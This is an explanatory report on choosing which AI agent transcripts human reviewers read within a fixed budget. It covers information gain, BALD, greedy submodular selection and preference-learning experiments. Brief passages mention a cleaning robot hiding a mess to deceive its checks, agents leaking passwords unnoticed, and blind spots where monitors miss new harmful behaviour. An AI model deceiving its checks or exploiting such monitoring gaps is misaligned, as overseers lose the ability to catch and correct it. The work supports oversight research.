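# Choosing which AI agent transcripts people should review when they cannot review them all

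## The selection problem and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or searching the web, and reading the results before acting again. Companies that run agents usually log this activity, partly so that people can check it. The logs grow far faster than people can read them, so people read only a small part. The selection problem is how to choose that part well. Research on it grew out of older work in statistics and decision theory on which measurements are worth making, and out of research on training AI systems with scarce human feedback.

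A *transcript* records what an agent saw during one run, any reasoning it wrote down, its actions and their results. Researchers also call this a "trajectory" or "trace". *TrajectoryDB* (2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of requests, messages and tool executions that an agent produces while completing a task. The stored record often also includes the model's settings, timings and error codes, and it can branch when an agent starts subagents. The *log* is the whole store of transcripts.

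The *overseer* is the person or group that the review is for and that acts on the results. A *reviewer* reads a chosen transcript and judges it. In a small team one person may do both jobs, while a large company may pay contractors to review. The *verdict* is the reviewer's conclusion, such as "acceptable" or "serious fault". The *selector* is the fixed rule, model or person that determines which transcripts reach reviewers. The *review budget* is the limit on how much people can read, measured in transcripts or hours.

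Suppose a company's agents have produced 10,000 transcripts, and the company has 40 hours of reviewer time. If each transcript takes 24 minutes to review, reviewers can read 100 of them, or 1%. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person.

The 24 minutes are an assumption, but a reasonable one, since annotators for *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of human checks on AI judges, needed about 20 minutes per transcript on one benchmark and 30 on another. Transcripts can also be very long. The failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026), reviewing every transcript is slow and cost-prohibitive whether people or AI models do it.

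### Choosing a set within a budget

Number the transcripts from 1 to $N$. Reviewing transcript $i$ costs $c_i$, and the budget is $B$. The selector picks a set $S$, the reviewers return the verdicts $Y_S$, and a function $V$ states what those verdicts are worth to the overseer. The problem is then

$$\max_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}} \ \mathbb{E}\left[V(Y_S)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le B.$$

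The expectation is needed because nobody knows the verdicts before the reviews. In the company's case, $N$ is 10,000, every $c_i$ is 24 minutes and $B$ is 2,400 minutes.

Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, study a general version of this problem, with temperature sensors in a building as their running example. They start with a probability distribution over everything unknown. A set of observations updates this distribution, and a reward function scores the updated distribution. The best set has the highest average score over all the values that might be observed.

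Their reward function can take several forms. One rewards low remaining uncertainty. This leads to information gain, which is the expected fall in uncertainty once a verdict is known. Another scores the best decision available after the observations. A third favours observations likely to reveal a dangerous condition, which they illustrate with fire detection.

Value is assigned to the whole set of selected transcripts, not to each one separately. If 50 transcripts show the same agent making the same mistake, the first review may be very useful and the fiftieth nearly worthless, although each transcript looks equally good by itself. A selector that scores transcripts one at a time and sends the top 100 can therefore waste much of its review budget on repeats of the same mistake. Comparing whole sets would avoid this, but there are about $6.5 \times 10^{241}$ ways to pick 100 transcripts from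 10,000, too many to check one by one. Krause and Guestrin found efficient exact algorithms for variables linked in a chain, such as successive readings from one sensor, but proved that the problem is intractable for somewhat more complex patterns of dependence. A selector for a real log will almost certainly have to approximate.

They also distinguish a budget from a penalty. With a penalty, the resources each observation uses count against its value, and it makes sense to stop once the next observation's penalty would exceed its value. With a budget, resource use matters only through the limit. The company has a budget because it has already set aside the 40 hours, and leaving some of them unused adds nothing to the value the formula calculates.

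### What the reviews are for

The formula leaves the choice of $V$ open, and overseers want different things from reviews. One overseer may want to train a model to predict her judgement, so that it can assess the transcripts nobody reads. Another may need to know how common a fault is before deciding whether to keep an agent in service. A third wants to find the faulty runs themselves, because each may require changing a leaked password or warning a customer.

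Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) showed in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* that these aims call for different choices. In active learning, a learner chooses which examples people label, and most research on it aims at an accurate model. Garnett and colleagues instead studied active search and active surveying. In active search, the value of a set of labels is the number of targets found. In active surveying, it is the negative of the variance in the estimated number of targets, so a more certain estimate scores higher. They point out that labels can serve either aim very well and still leave a model that is wrong about large parts of the data.

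Suppose the company can review one more transcript and has three candidates. Transcript A has a 90% chance of containing a serious fault, and Transcript B has a 50% chance. Transcript C has only a 10% chance, but it comes from a group of 2,000 near-identical runs that are either all faulty or all sound. The company would learn nothing about any other run from reviewing A or B.

An overseer hunting for faults should send A for review, because with only one review left, the best search policy is to pick the most likely target. An overseer counting faults should send C, because the verdict on it would reduce the variance of the count by 360,000 ($2{,}000^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$), compared with 0.09 for A and 0.25 for B. For teaching a model, one of the simplest rules in active learning is uncertainty sampling, which picks the case whose probability is closest to one half, in this case B. A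 better teaching rule might well pick C, because one label there settles 2,000 cases.

Choosing C for counting assumes that the 2,000 runs are alike. If they are not, a single verdict could throw the estimate off by hundreds of faults. This is one reason to keep some reviews for transcripts chosen at random. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, advise practitioners to combine a random baseline with targeted signals. They warn that a small random batch can miss rare cases and that an extreme value, such as an unusually slow run, may have nothing to do with quality. Each review the company uses on a random transcript leaves one fewer for the search, so it has to decide how much each purpose matters before it can say which 100 transcripts are best.

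### When the choice happens

The company chooses from a finished log. The corresponding setting in machine learning is called pool-based active learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) contrasts it with selective sampling, where the learner decides about each case as it arrives.

An agent can also ask for help while it works. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its reward, a numerical score, only when it asks. Each request incurs a fixed query cost, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward minus its total query costs. The researchers assume that the answer comes at once and that the agent can ask only about its current step. They concede that keeping a person on call to answer without delay is itself expensive.

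Neither assumption applies to log review. The reviewer can answer days later and can open any past run. But the agent has already acted, so a verdict can prevent only later harm.

One of their observations also applies to logs, though. Every chess game begins from the same position, so learning the reward for that position cannot improve anyone's play, and an agent should never use a query on it. Likewise, an overseer who reviews transcripts to make a decision should spend none of her 40 hours on one if no possible verdict on it would change that decision, however strange the run looks.

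A separate choice is whether to pick all 100 transcripts at the start or to pick each one after seeing the verdicts so far. Krause and Guestrin call the first subset selection and the second a conditional plan. A small example from Garnett and colleagues, with illustrative percentages, shows how a conditional plan can find more faults. Suppose reviewers can read two of three transcripts. Transcripts 1 and 2 come from the same script and are either both faulty or both sound, with a 20% chance of being faulty. Transcript 3 is unrelated and has a 30% chance of being faulty. The best fixed pair is transcript 3 with either of the others, which finds 0.5 faults on average. A conditional plan should start with transcript 1, then move to transcript 2 if the first is faulty or transcript 3 if it is sound. This finds 0.64 faults on average.

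The gain depends on looking ahead. A selector that always picks the transcript most likely to contain a fault begins with transcript 3 and ends up with 0.5 again. Garnett and colleagues proved that a policy that looks further ahead can beat a shorter-sighted one by an arbitrarily large factor if the cases are arranged suitably. But the time needed to compute the best choice grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead. Krueger and colleagues describe a related problem with agents that value only the next answer. Because one more answer rarely changes its decision, such an agent stops asking too early, even when ten more would have changed it.

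Proofs of this kind rely on cases built to make the point, and the gains elsewhere may be much smaller. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) simulates a task close to the company's counting task, in which human labels correct an AI's estimates on 100 questions. An adaptive policy needed 17.9% to 22.7% fewer labels to match the error of 1,000 to 2,000 labels spread evenly. This reduction is useful, but it was measured on synthetic data.

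### From training feedback to oversight

In his essay *Efficient feedback*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano emphasised how much human time it takes to judge an AI system's work. For a system that answers questions, people could write example answers once and reuse them to train many systems, but this would push each system to answer as a person does, even where another approach would work better. They could instead score the system's own answers, but those scores apply only to that system, and its answers change during training, so people have to keep scoring. Christiano proposed three ways to save their time: train a second model to predict the scores, ask people only about the most informative cases, and learn from unscored data as well.

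In *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning* (2016) he turned this into a measurable problem. An agent works through many episodes, each a complete attempt at a task, and sees its reward on only some of them. Those episodes may be picked at random, or the agent may request the reward where it expects to learn most. Christiano suggested scoring a method by $N + 1000F$, where $N$ is the number of episodes it needs and $F$ is the number of times it requests feedback. Lower scores are better, and one request counts as much as 1,000 episodes. A method that needs 10,000 episodes and 100 requests scores 110,000, which is worse than the 90,000 scored by a method that needs 50,000 episodes but only 40 requests.

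Amodei and colleagues (2016) took up the idea in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, under the heading "scalable oversight". Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, it would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody can inspect every cleaning that closely. Training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and these can mislead. They proposed combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and learning when the quick ones are reliable. They also hoped that the rare thorough checks would discourage deception, because a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes visible dirt useless as a guide to its real reward, and so harms its own learning. As a first experiment, they suggested showing the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes.

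*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. People compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long. To choose the pairs, the researchers trained several models to predict which clip a person would prefer, then asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. This method did worse than random choice on some tasks. The researchers called it a crude approximation and said it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of information.

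That result is a reason not to assume that every sophisticated selection method beats random choice. It applies only loosely to agent logs, because each comparison took a person 3 to 5 seconds, while the company's reviews take roughly 300 to 500 times as long. A bad pick therefore wastes far more time, and missing a good one is also a greater loss.

### Oversight as a matter of quantity

Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, describes an AI that takes a great many actions. People could understand any one of them if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for every action, so they need better oversight per hour of human work. Shlegeris thinks this situation is more central to scalable oversight than the one people often picture, in which an AI's actions are too subtle for any human to understand, but accepts that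 the latter can also happen.

He grants that the distinction disappears for extremely subtle actions, where a proper check would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the risk to come from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. If such a system took a dangerous action, spending the project's whole budget on examining it would probably reveal the danger, but a check within the budget actually set aside for one action might easily miss it.

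A commenter on the post asked what it means to understand a single action, such as one left turn by an AI solving a maze, apart from the plan behind it. The reply gave the example of a coding agent that fixes a bug and submits the change. A reviewer has to judge how good the change is and whether it does harm, such as adding a security hole. The reviewer may read the whole transcript to decide, but doesn't need to know the best possible fix. On this view, the run is often the natural unit of review, because a single step may make sense only in context.

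If the company spread its 40 hours evenly over the log, each transcript would get 14.4 seconds, which is too short to be useful. By selecting, it can instead give some transcripts 24 minutes each and skip the rest. It can also change the length of each review. The same 40 hours would allow 400 six-minute reviews, which might catch an agent deleting the wrong files, or 20 two-hour reviews, which might uncover a security hole hidden in working code. Shlegeris asks for research on this trade-off between the number and quality of human judgements, and suggests that training powerful models may call for far fewer and far more expensive judgements than developers use today.

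He also distinguishes throughput from latency. Throughput is too low when the budget covers too few judgements of the required quality. Latency is too high when judgements arrive too late, for instance while agents sit idle waiting for approval of a risky action. More reviewers working in parallel would raise the company's throughput. They would help less if the selector picks each transcript based on the previous verdict, because the 100 reviews then have to happen one after another. At 24 minutes each, the last verdict arrives after a full working week.

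## Information gain as the measure of a useful review

Suppose the company wants its 100 reviews to teach a model the overseer's standard, so that the model can judge the other 9,900 transcripts. The selector then needs to estimate how much each review would teach the model. One measure is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the standard after a reviewer gives a verdict. It has a sound theoretical basis, including a proof that limits how far a simple method of building the whole set can fall short of the best possible set, but its results against random selection are mixed.

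### What one verdict can teach

Let $Y$ be the verdict on a transcript, and to keep the arithmetic small let it be either "bad" or "acceptable". If the probability of "bad" is $p$, the entropy of the verdict, in bits, is

$$H(Y) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is. It is 1 bit when both verdicts are equally likely, 0.47 bits when "bad" has probability 0.9, and zero when the verdict is certain.

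Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the company does not know about the overseer's standard. In the simplest case there are two hypotheses. Under the strict one, she objects whenever an agent changes a file outside its task. Under the lenient one, she objects only if the change does damage. The company thinks the two equally likely. The information gain from reviewing a transcript is then

$$I(\theta;Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(Y\mid\theta)\right].$$

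The subtracted term is the average entropy that would remain for someone who already knew the standard. It comes from reviewers' mistakes and gaps in the record, and learning more about the standard does not reduce it. Subtracting it leaves the uncertainty that comes from not knowing what the overseer wants.

Here are four transcripts with invented probabilities.

| Transcript | Chance of "bad" if strict | Chance of "bad" if lenient | Entropy of verdict (bits) | Entropy left if standard known (bits) | Gain (bits) |
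|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless edit outside the task | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Unrequested upgrade of a shared library | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Record cut off before the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Customer database deleted | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If a reviewer calls the harmless edit "bad", the probability of the strict hypothesis rises from 50% to 90%, and if the reviewer calls it "acceptable", the probability of the lenient hypothesis rises by the same amount. Either way, uncertainty about the standard falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits, which matches the formula.

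Uncertainty sampling, which picks the transcript whose verdict is least predictable, ranks the harmless edit and the cut-off record equally, because each verdict has an entropy of 1 bit. But the company would learn nothing about the standard from reviewing the cut-off record, since both hypotheses give its verdict a 50% chance of going either way. If the only choices were the cut-off record and the library upgrade, uncertainty sampling would pick the cut-off record, and the company would miss the 0.40 bits of information it could have gained from the upgrade.

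Reviewing the run with the deleted database provides no information gain either, because both hypotheses predict the same verdict. An overseer looking for faults would still want to see that run immediately.

### From Lindley to BALD

The measure comes from Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). Claude Shannon had worked out how much the output of a noisy channel reveals about the message sent through it. Lindley replaced the message with an unknown parameter and the output with experimental data. He intended the measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision, so value of information needs separate treatment. In 1992 David MacKay applied it to choosing training data for neural networks.

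Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made it practical for a wider range of models. The obvious way to compute the gain is to start from the uncertainty about $\theta$:

$$I(\theta;Y) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}\left[H(\theta\mid Y)\right].$$

With this version, the selector has to compute how its beliefs would change after each possible verdict on each transcript. For 10,000 transcripts and two verdicts, that means 20,000 updates before the first review. It also has to compute the entropy over all of a model's parameters, which is usually intractable. The version that starts from $H(Y)$ gives the same answer using only the current beliefs and the entropy of a two-way outcome. Houlsby and colleagues called the resulting rule BALD, for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It favors transcripts for which each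 plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction but the predictions conflict.

They tested BALD against random choice and several other active learning methods on three artificial datasets and eleven real ones. One artificial dataset had a block of points with noisy labels on the boundary between the two classes. Maximum entropy sampling, which this report calls uncertainty sampling, did poorly on it. So did a committee of models that cast plain votes, because a model that is 51% sure of "bad" counts as much as one that is 99% sure. Across the classification datasets, every other method needed more labels on average than BALD to reach 97.5% of the performance available from labelling everything. The closest method needed a median of only 1.4 more labels, but took far more computing time.

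On many of the real datasets, though, maximum entropy sampling did as well as BALD. Houlsby and colleagues took this as a sign that those labels contained little noise, and without noise the two rules are identical. Maximum entropy sampling is therefore good enough for the company if few of its transcripts would leave a reviewer unsure even with a perfect grasp of the standard, and BALD's subtraction becomes more useful as the number of such transcripts grows.

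### From one transcript to a hundred

The gains from separate transcripts cannot simply be added together. Suppose the company reviews the harmless edit and then a similar harmless edit from another run, and that slips in the two verdicts are independent. Both verdicts are "bad" with probability 0.41, both are "acceptable" with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09. The entropy of the pair is 1.68 bits, of which 0.94 would remain if the standard were known. The two reviews therefore yield 0.74 bits together, so the second adds only 0.21 to the first one's 0.53. A third would add 0.12. The total cannot exceed the initial uncertainty of 1 bit, however many transcripts the company reviews. An exact duplicate of the first transcript adds nothing if the reviewer would give it the same verdict again.

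Mathematicians call this pattern of diminishing returns submodularity. Write $F(S) = I(\theta;Y_S)$ for the gain from reviewing a set $S$. The function $F$ is submodular if, whenever $A$ is part of a larger set $B$ and $x$ is outside both,

$$F(A\cup\{x\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B\cup\{x\}) - F(B).$$

In words, a transcript adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one that contains it.

There are far too many sets of 100 transcripts to compare, but a greedy algorithm can build one set step by step. It picks the transcript with the largest gain, then keeps adding whichever transcript increases the total most until it has 100. This takes just under a million evaluations. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if $F$ is submodular, is zero for the empty set and never falls as the set grows, the greedy set achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the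 best possible value. This version of the result assumes that every transcript takes the same time to read.

The proof compares the greedy set, at any point in its construction, with the best set of 100. Adding all 100 members of the best set to the greedy set would close the gap in value between the two. Because returns diminish, at least one of those members would close at least a hundredth of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well as that member. Each step therefore leaves at most 99% of the gap, so after 100 steps at most $0.99^{100}$, or about 36.6%, of the original gap remains.

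The company can do all this before any review, because $F$ averages over the verdicts that reviewers might give. It can also use the greedy rule to choose one transcript at a time, updating its beliefs after each verdict. Houlsby and colleagues do this and cite earlier proofs that this step-by-step policy can perform nearly as well as the best one.

#### When the guarantee fails

Krause and Guestrin showed in a 2005 paper that information gain is submodular when the observations are independent of one another once $\theta$ is known. Without that condition, it may not be. For verdicts, the condition means that any dependence between two of them must come from the overseer's standard.

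A shared reviewer can break this condition. Suppose one person reviews two transcripts, and the company has no idea whether he is harsh or mild. A harsh reviewer would rate the first transcript "bad" and a mild one would rate it "acceptable", whatever the overseer's standard, so that rating alone gives no information about the standard. The second transcript gets "bad" if the reviewer is harsh, the standard is strict, or both. Its rating gives 0.31 bits of information about the standard on its own, but 0.50 bits once the first rating has shown whether the reviewer is harsh. Because the first review makes the second more informative, the 63% guarantee no longer holds.

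The company could make the reviewer's harshness part of $\theta$. This restores independence, but the selector would then also favor reviews that reveal how harsh he is. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of BALD that averages over such nuisance parameters and counts only information about the parameters of interest. This version measures the right quantity, but it makes the reviews dependent again. As late as 2010, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer described the effects of dependence between observations on Lindley's measure as unexplored.

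Near-duplicates cause a different error, which is probably more common in agent logs because agents often run the same script hundreds of times. If a model treats mistakes in the verdicts on two almost identical runs as independent, it assigns the second verdict 0.21 bits of information gain when the true figure is close to zero. The greedy algorithm will then select more near-duplicates than it should.

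#### Diversity as a cheap substitute

A selector can instead avoid similar transcripts directly. It converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and picks transcripts whose embeddings are far apart. One simple method sorts the log into 100 clusters and sends one transcript from each to reviewers. This approach needs no model of the verdicts, so the company could use it on the first day.

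But reviewers may still learn little from a varied set of transcripts. A cluster of cut-off transcripts would be reviewed just like any other cluster. An embedding that mostly reflects topic may also place a safe run next to a harmful one that differs by a single command.

Some methods combine diversity with a measure of uncertainty. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, give each candidate a list of numbers $g$ that describes how training on it would change the model. They score the candidate by

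$$\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g},$$

where the matrix $V$ keeps a running total of the directions already covered. Take two-number lists and let $V$ start as the identity matrix. A candidate with $g=(1,0)$ scores 1. After the selector picks it, an identical candidate scores 0.71, while one with $g=(0,1)$ still scores 1. After four such picks the identical candidate is down to 0.45. Because $V$ depends only on which items the selector has picked, the selector can update it within a batch, before any labels come back.

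Similar matrices appear in the older theory of experimental design, which is about choosing the measurements that best determine a model's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, describes methods that choose pairs to maximize the determinant of the Fisher information, a matrix that summarizes how precisely the data determine the parameters. It considers these methods better founded than uncertainty sampling. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies experimental design to human preferences and compares eight scoring rules on language models. But Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the classical criteria ignore the structure of preference data. In their tests, two algorithms they designed for that structure needed fewer labels than existing methods.

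### Disagreement within an ensemble

Two hypotheses are enough for arithmetic, but nobody can list every standard that an overseer might hold. Selectors usually approximate the list with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same verdicts but with different random starting weights or different samples of the data. Each model serves as one plausible version of the overseer's standard. If there are $K$ models and model $k$ gives transcript $x$ a probability $p_k$ of being bad, the estimated gain is

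$$H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k).$$

Four models with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 give an estimate of 0.40 bits. Four models that all answer 0.5 give zero.

Training many large language models separately would take a lot of compute, so researchers usually train one and attach several small networks, called heads, to it. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this design for reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an answer. The average of the heads' scores is the prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. During training, a penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting point so that the heads stay different. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies a similar design to a model of about nine billion parameters. An extra input from 0 to 100 determines whether the model returns its single best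 estimate or the answer of one ensemble member.

Disagreement between heads can be an artefact when people only compare answers, because comparisons reveal only the differences between scores. If one head scores every answer five points higher than another, the standard deviation of their scores is large even though they make the same prediction about every comparison. *RewardUQ* warns that this can make uncertainty estimates badly calibrated and regularizes the heads to prevent it. A selector that uses probabilities of a "bad" verdict avoids this particular problem.

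The information-gain formula leaves out the uncertainty that all the models share, but that uncertainty may be worth keeping in practice. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) studies models that judge each step of a chain of reasoning, which is fairly similar to judging an agent's steps. It measures both the uncertainty of one model's prediction and the disagreement across an ensemble, and reports that the two complement each other. One explanation might be that a few similar heads can agree on a prediction even when they are all likely to be wrong, and that low confidence in the prediction reveals some of these cases.

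### Early tests with human feedback

To test selection by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random choice and left the rest of the method unchanged. Random choice sometimes did better. They averaged five runs on each simulated robot task, with 700 comparisons per run, and three runs on each Atari game, with 5,500 comparisons per run. A program answered the comparisons using the task's or game's true reward, so human error cannot explain why disagreement sometimes did worse.

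They do not say what does explain them. One possible cause is that their rule scored each pair of clips separately, so a batch could fill up with similar pairs. Another is that a handful of models trained on a few hundred comparisons gives only a rough estimate of what remains uncertain.

In another ablation from the same paper, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, and the agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. The company would face a similar problem if it changed its agents but kept using a model trained on old verdicts. However well it had chosen those verdicts, they would provide little information about behaviour that did not exist when reviewers gave them.

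*Asking Easy Questions* (2019), by Erdem Bıyık and colleagues, considers how hard a question is for the person answering it. In their setting, a robot learns what someone wants by showing several possible movements and asking which is best. They interpret information gain as the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. In one of their examples, the robot is equally unsure about the answers to two questions, but one is as hard as possible for the person and the other is as easy as possible. Information gain favours the easy one. Volume removal, an earlier criterion, does not make this trade-off.

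"Easy" here means that someone who knows the standard would answer with confidence, even if the answer takes time. In log review, a fault may be so subtle that a reviewer with 24 minutes can only guess. A transcript containing it would have a low gain because the company would learn little about the overseer's standard from the review, even though it may be the run that someone should study for a day.

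### Tests on language models

Researchers have also tested active selection on the preference data used to train language models, including in several more studies from 2025 and 2026. In most of these studies, an AI judge or reward model supplied the labels because human labels would have cost too much. Several use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of answers, with one marked as better.

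Lin and colleagues report the most favourable comparison. In each round they generated three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each method chose 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs for labelling. They tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and on answering questions at length. Models trained on pairs chosen by ActiveDPO generally wrote answers with higher average rewards than models trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two other active methods. One of those two methods, which picks pairs with large differences in predicted reward, did worse than random choice on one of the models. Lin and colleagues also observe that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models.

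The labels in this test came from a reward model trained on human preferences, and a reward model also graded the results. A method could therefore have scored well by producing results that the reward model rated highly but people would not.

Two of their side experiments are relevant to transcripts. Answer length distorted their scores until they rescaled every $g$ to the same size. Agent runs vary much more in length than these answers, so a similar score for transcripts might partly measure run length. They also trained two copies of one model on different material and gave both the same three sets of preference data. The set that helped one copy most helped the other least. How informative data is depends on what the model has already learned, so the company should not expect a list of transcripts chosen for one model to suit another.

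*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result: active selection gave no consistent improvement over choosing pairs at random. Its active method first chose the prompts with the most unpredictable answers, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in predicted reward. This is a version of the rival method that Lin and colleagues had found unreliable, and it does not calculate information gain. The tests covered four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with 10,000 examples for each of three kinds of task and several AI judges. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, training on random pairs won more comparisons for all three models tested. For one of them, the version trained on random pairs beat the starting model 85% of the time, while the version trained on actively selected pairs beat it 66% of the time.

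Active selection did help in some unstable runs. With the smallest Gemma model and a weak judge, training on random pairs sometimes ruined the model's general abilities. Average benchmark accuracy fell by 12.4 points, though this varied greatly between runs, compared with only 0.4 points under active selection. The same experiments show that a win rate can be misleading. In one series of runs, the model's answers got shorter until it returned nothing for every test prompt, yet the judge still preferred it to the original model more than 70% of the time.

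Oh and colleagues also object to the active method's computing time. A cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with that method and 9 seconds with random choice. The delay is a serious drawback when the judge is an AI model that answers at once, but it would hardly matter to the company, since three minutes of computing is short compared with 24 minutes of reading. Lin and colleagues defend their own method's overhead with the same argument.

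The most detailed comparison comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They collected answers to each prompt from a pool of 30 language models and used various rules to choose which two answers an AI judge would compare. They used each resulting dataset to fine-tune a language model and, separately, to train a reward model that predicts preferences. The table shows the improvement over the starting model for five of the rules.

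| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Improvement after fine-tuning | Improvement in predicting preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about which is better (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One likely good and one likely poor answer (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Always one large and one small model (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

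Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the fine-tuning column and below 0.02 in the prediction column as noise. InfoMax, the rule closest to choosing purely by disagreement, was clearly worse than random choice for fine-tuning and about level with it for predicting preferences. DeltaUCB and DRTS, which select for a gap in quality, did much better than both InfoMax and random choice for fine-tuning. They also beat random choice at predicting preferences, though only DeltaUCB was clearly ahead of InfoMax on that task. With DeltaUCB or DRTS, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think a large gap gives a cleaner signal, whereas a model learns little from an uncertain comparison between two strong answers.

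The company wants a model of the overseer's judgement, so its aim is close to what the prediction column measures. On that measure, choosing by uncertainty made no clear difference, and DeltaUCB had a real but moderate advantage. A quality gap has no obvious equivalent when reviewers judge one transcript at a time, though the nearest may be a mixture of runs that look clearly good and runs that look clearly bad. DeltaQwen, which used no labels, had the best fine-tuning score of the five, but its data were by far the worst for learning to predict preferences. Judging a selection rule by the wrong outcome can therefore be misleading.

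*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) supports a similar conclusion with a proof that a family of selection rules can keep collecting comparisons for an extremely long time without resolving the most important uncertainties. The paper's alternative selects each comparison to learn about the differences in reward that matter most for improving the model's behaviour, which is an example of seeking information gain about a chosen question.

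The largest reported reduction in the number of comparisons needed for training is in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, its method matched the results of ordinary training on 200,000. The method used an ensemble to choose informative comparisons, but it also changed how the model learned from them, so the tenfold difference is not due to selection alone.

None of this work tests selection on agent transcripts with human reviewers. Most of it uses budgets of thousands of labels, while the company has 100. A small budget could favour careful selection, because each wasted review is a larger share of the total, but it could equally favour random choice, because the selector has few verdicts to learn from.

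### Trusting the model that computes the gain

The selector calculates the gain only from its own model of the overseer. If that model is wrong, the gain is wrong too, and the greedy algorithm's 63% guarantee then applies to a quantity that the company has no reason to want.

Overconfidence alone can greatly inflate the estimated information gain. The estimate for the harmless edit was 0.53 bits because the model put the chance of "bad" at 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.1 under the other. If the true figures are 0.6 and 0.4, the expected gain is 0.03 bits, about one eighteenth as much. The company would also conclude too much from the review, because a single "bad" verdict should raise the probability of the strict hypothesis from 50% to 60%, but the model raises it to 90%.

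A selector can reduce its calculated uncertainty without learning anything. Houlsby and colleagues saw this with an older method that is also designed to maximize information but uses a cruder approximation. On the dataset with the noisy block, it kept choosing points of one class from within the noise. Its calculated uncertainty fell quickly, but its accuracy did not improve to match.

BALD sometimes chose cases badly at the start. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that when there are very few labels, the model may fit them too closely and then select abnormal cases. They address this by picking the first few cases at random. For the company, that might mean 20 random reviews before the selector starts choosing.

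Blind spots are harder to fix, because adding more of the reviews the selector prefers does not expose them. Suppose agents begin passing customers' passwords to one another, and no past verdict covers anything similar. Every model in the ensemble might give these runs a 5% chance of being bad. Because the models agree, the calculated gain is zero, so the selector never sends these runs to a reviewer and the models never receive the verdicts that could correct them. The risk is especially high when the models are heads attached to one language model, since none of them can use a feature that the shared model fails to represent. If 200 of the 10,000 transcripts showed the behaviour, 20 transcripts chosen at random instead would have about a one in three chance of including at least one of them.

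Every selector that learns from past verdicts has this weakness, including one that sends reviewers the runs that look worst. Random choice avoids it only by ignoring what the company already knows. In tests by Houlsby and colleagues, BALD beat random choice even with approximate models, but the cases came from fixed datasets. New agents and tasks keep changing what the logs contain, so verdicts on last month's runs may be a poor guide to this month's.

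The company can at least check its model against the 20 random reviews. If they include transcripts that the model rated 90% likely to be bad, about nine in ten of those should be bad. The 80 transcripts that the selector chose cannot provide this check by themselves, because the selector picked them for being unusual. If the company knows each transcript's chance of selection, it can correct for this by weighting the results.

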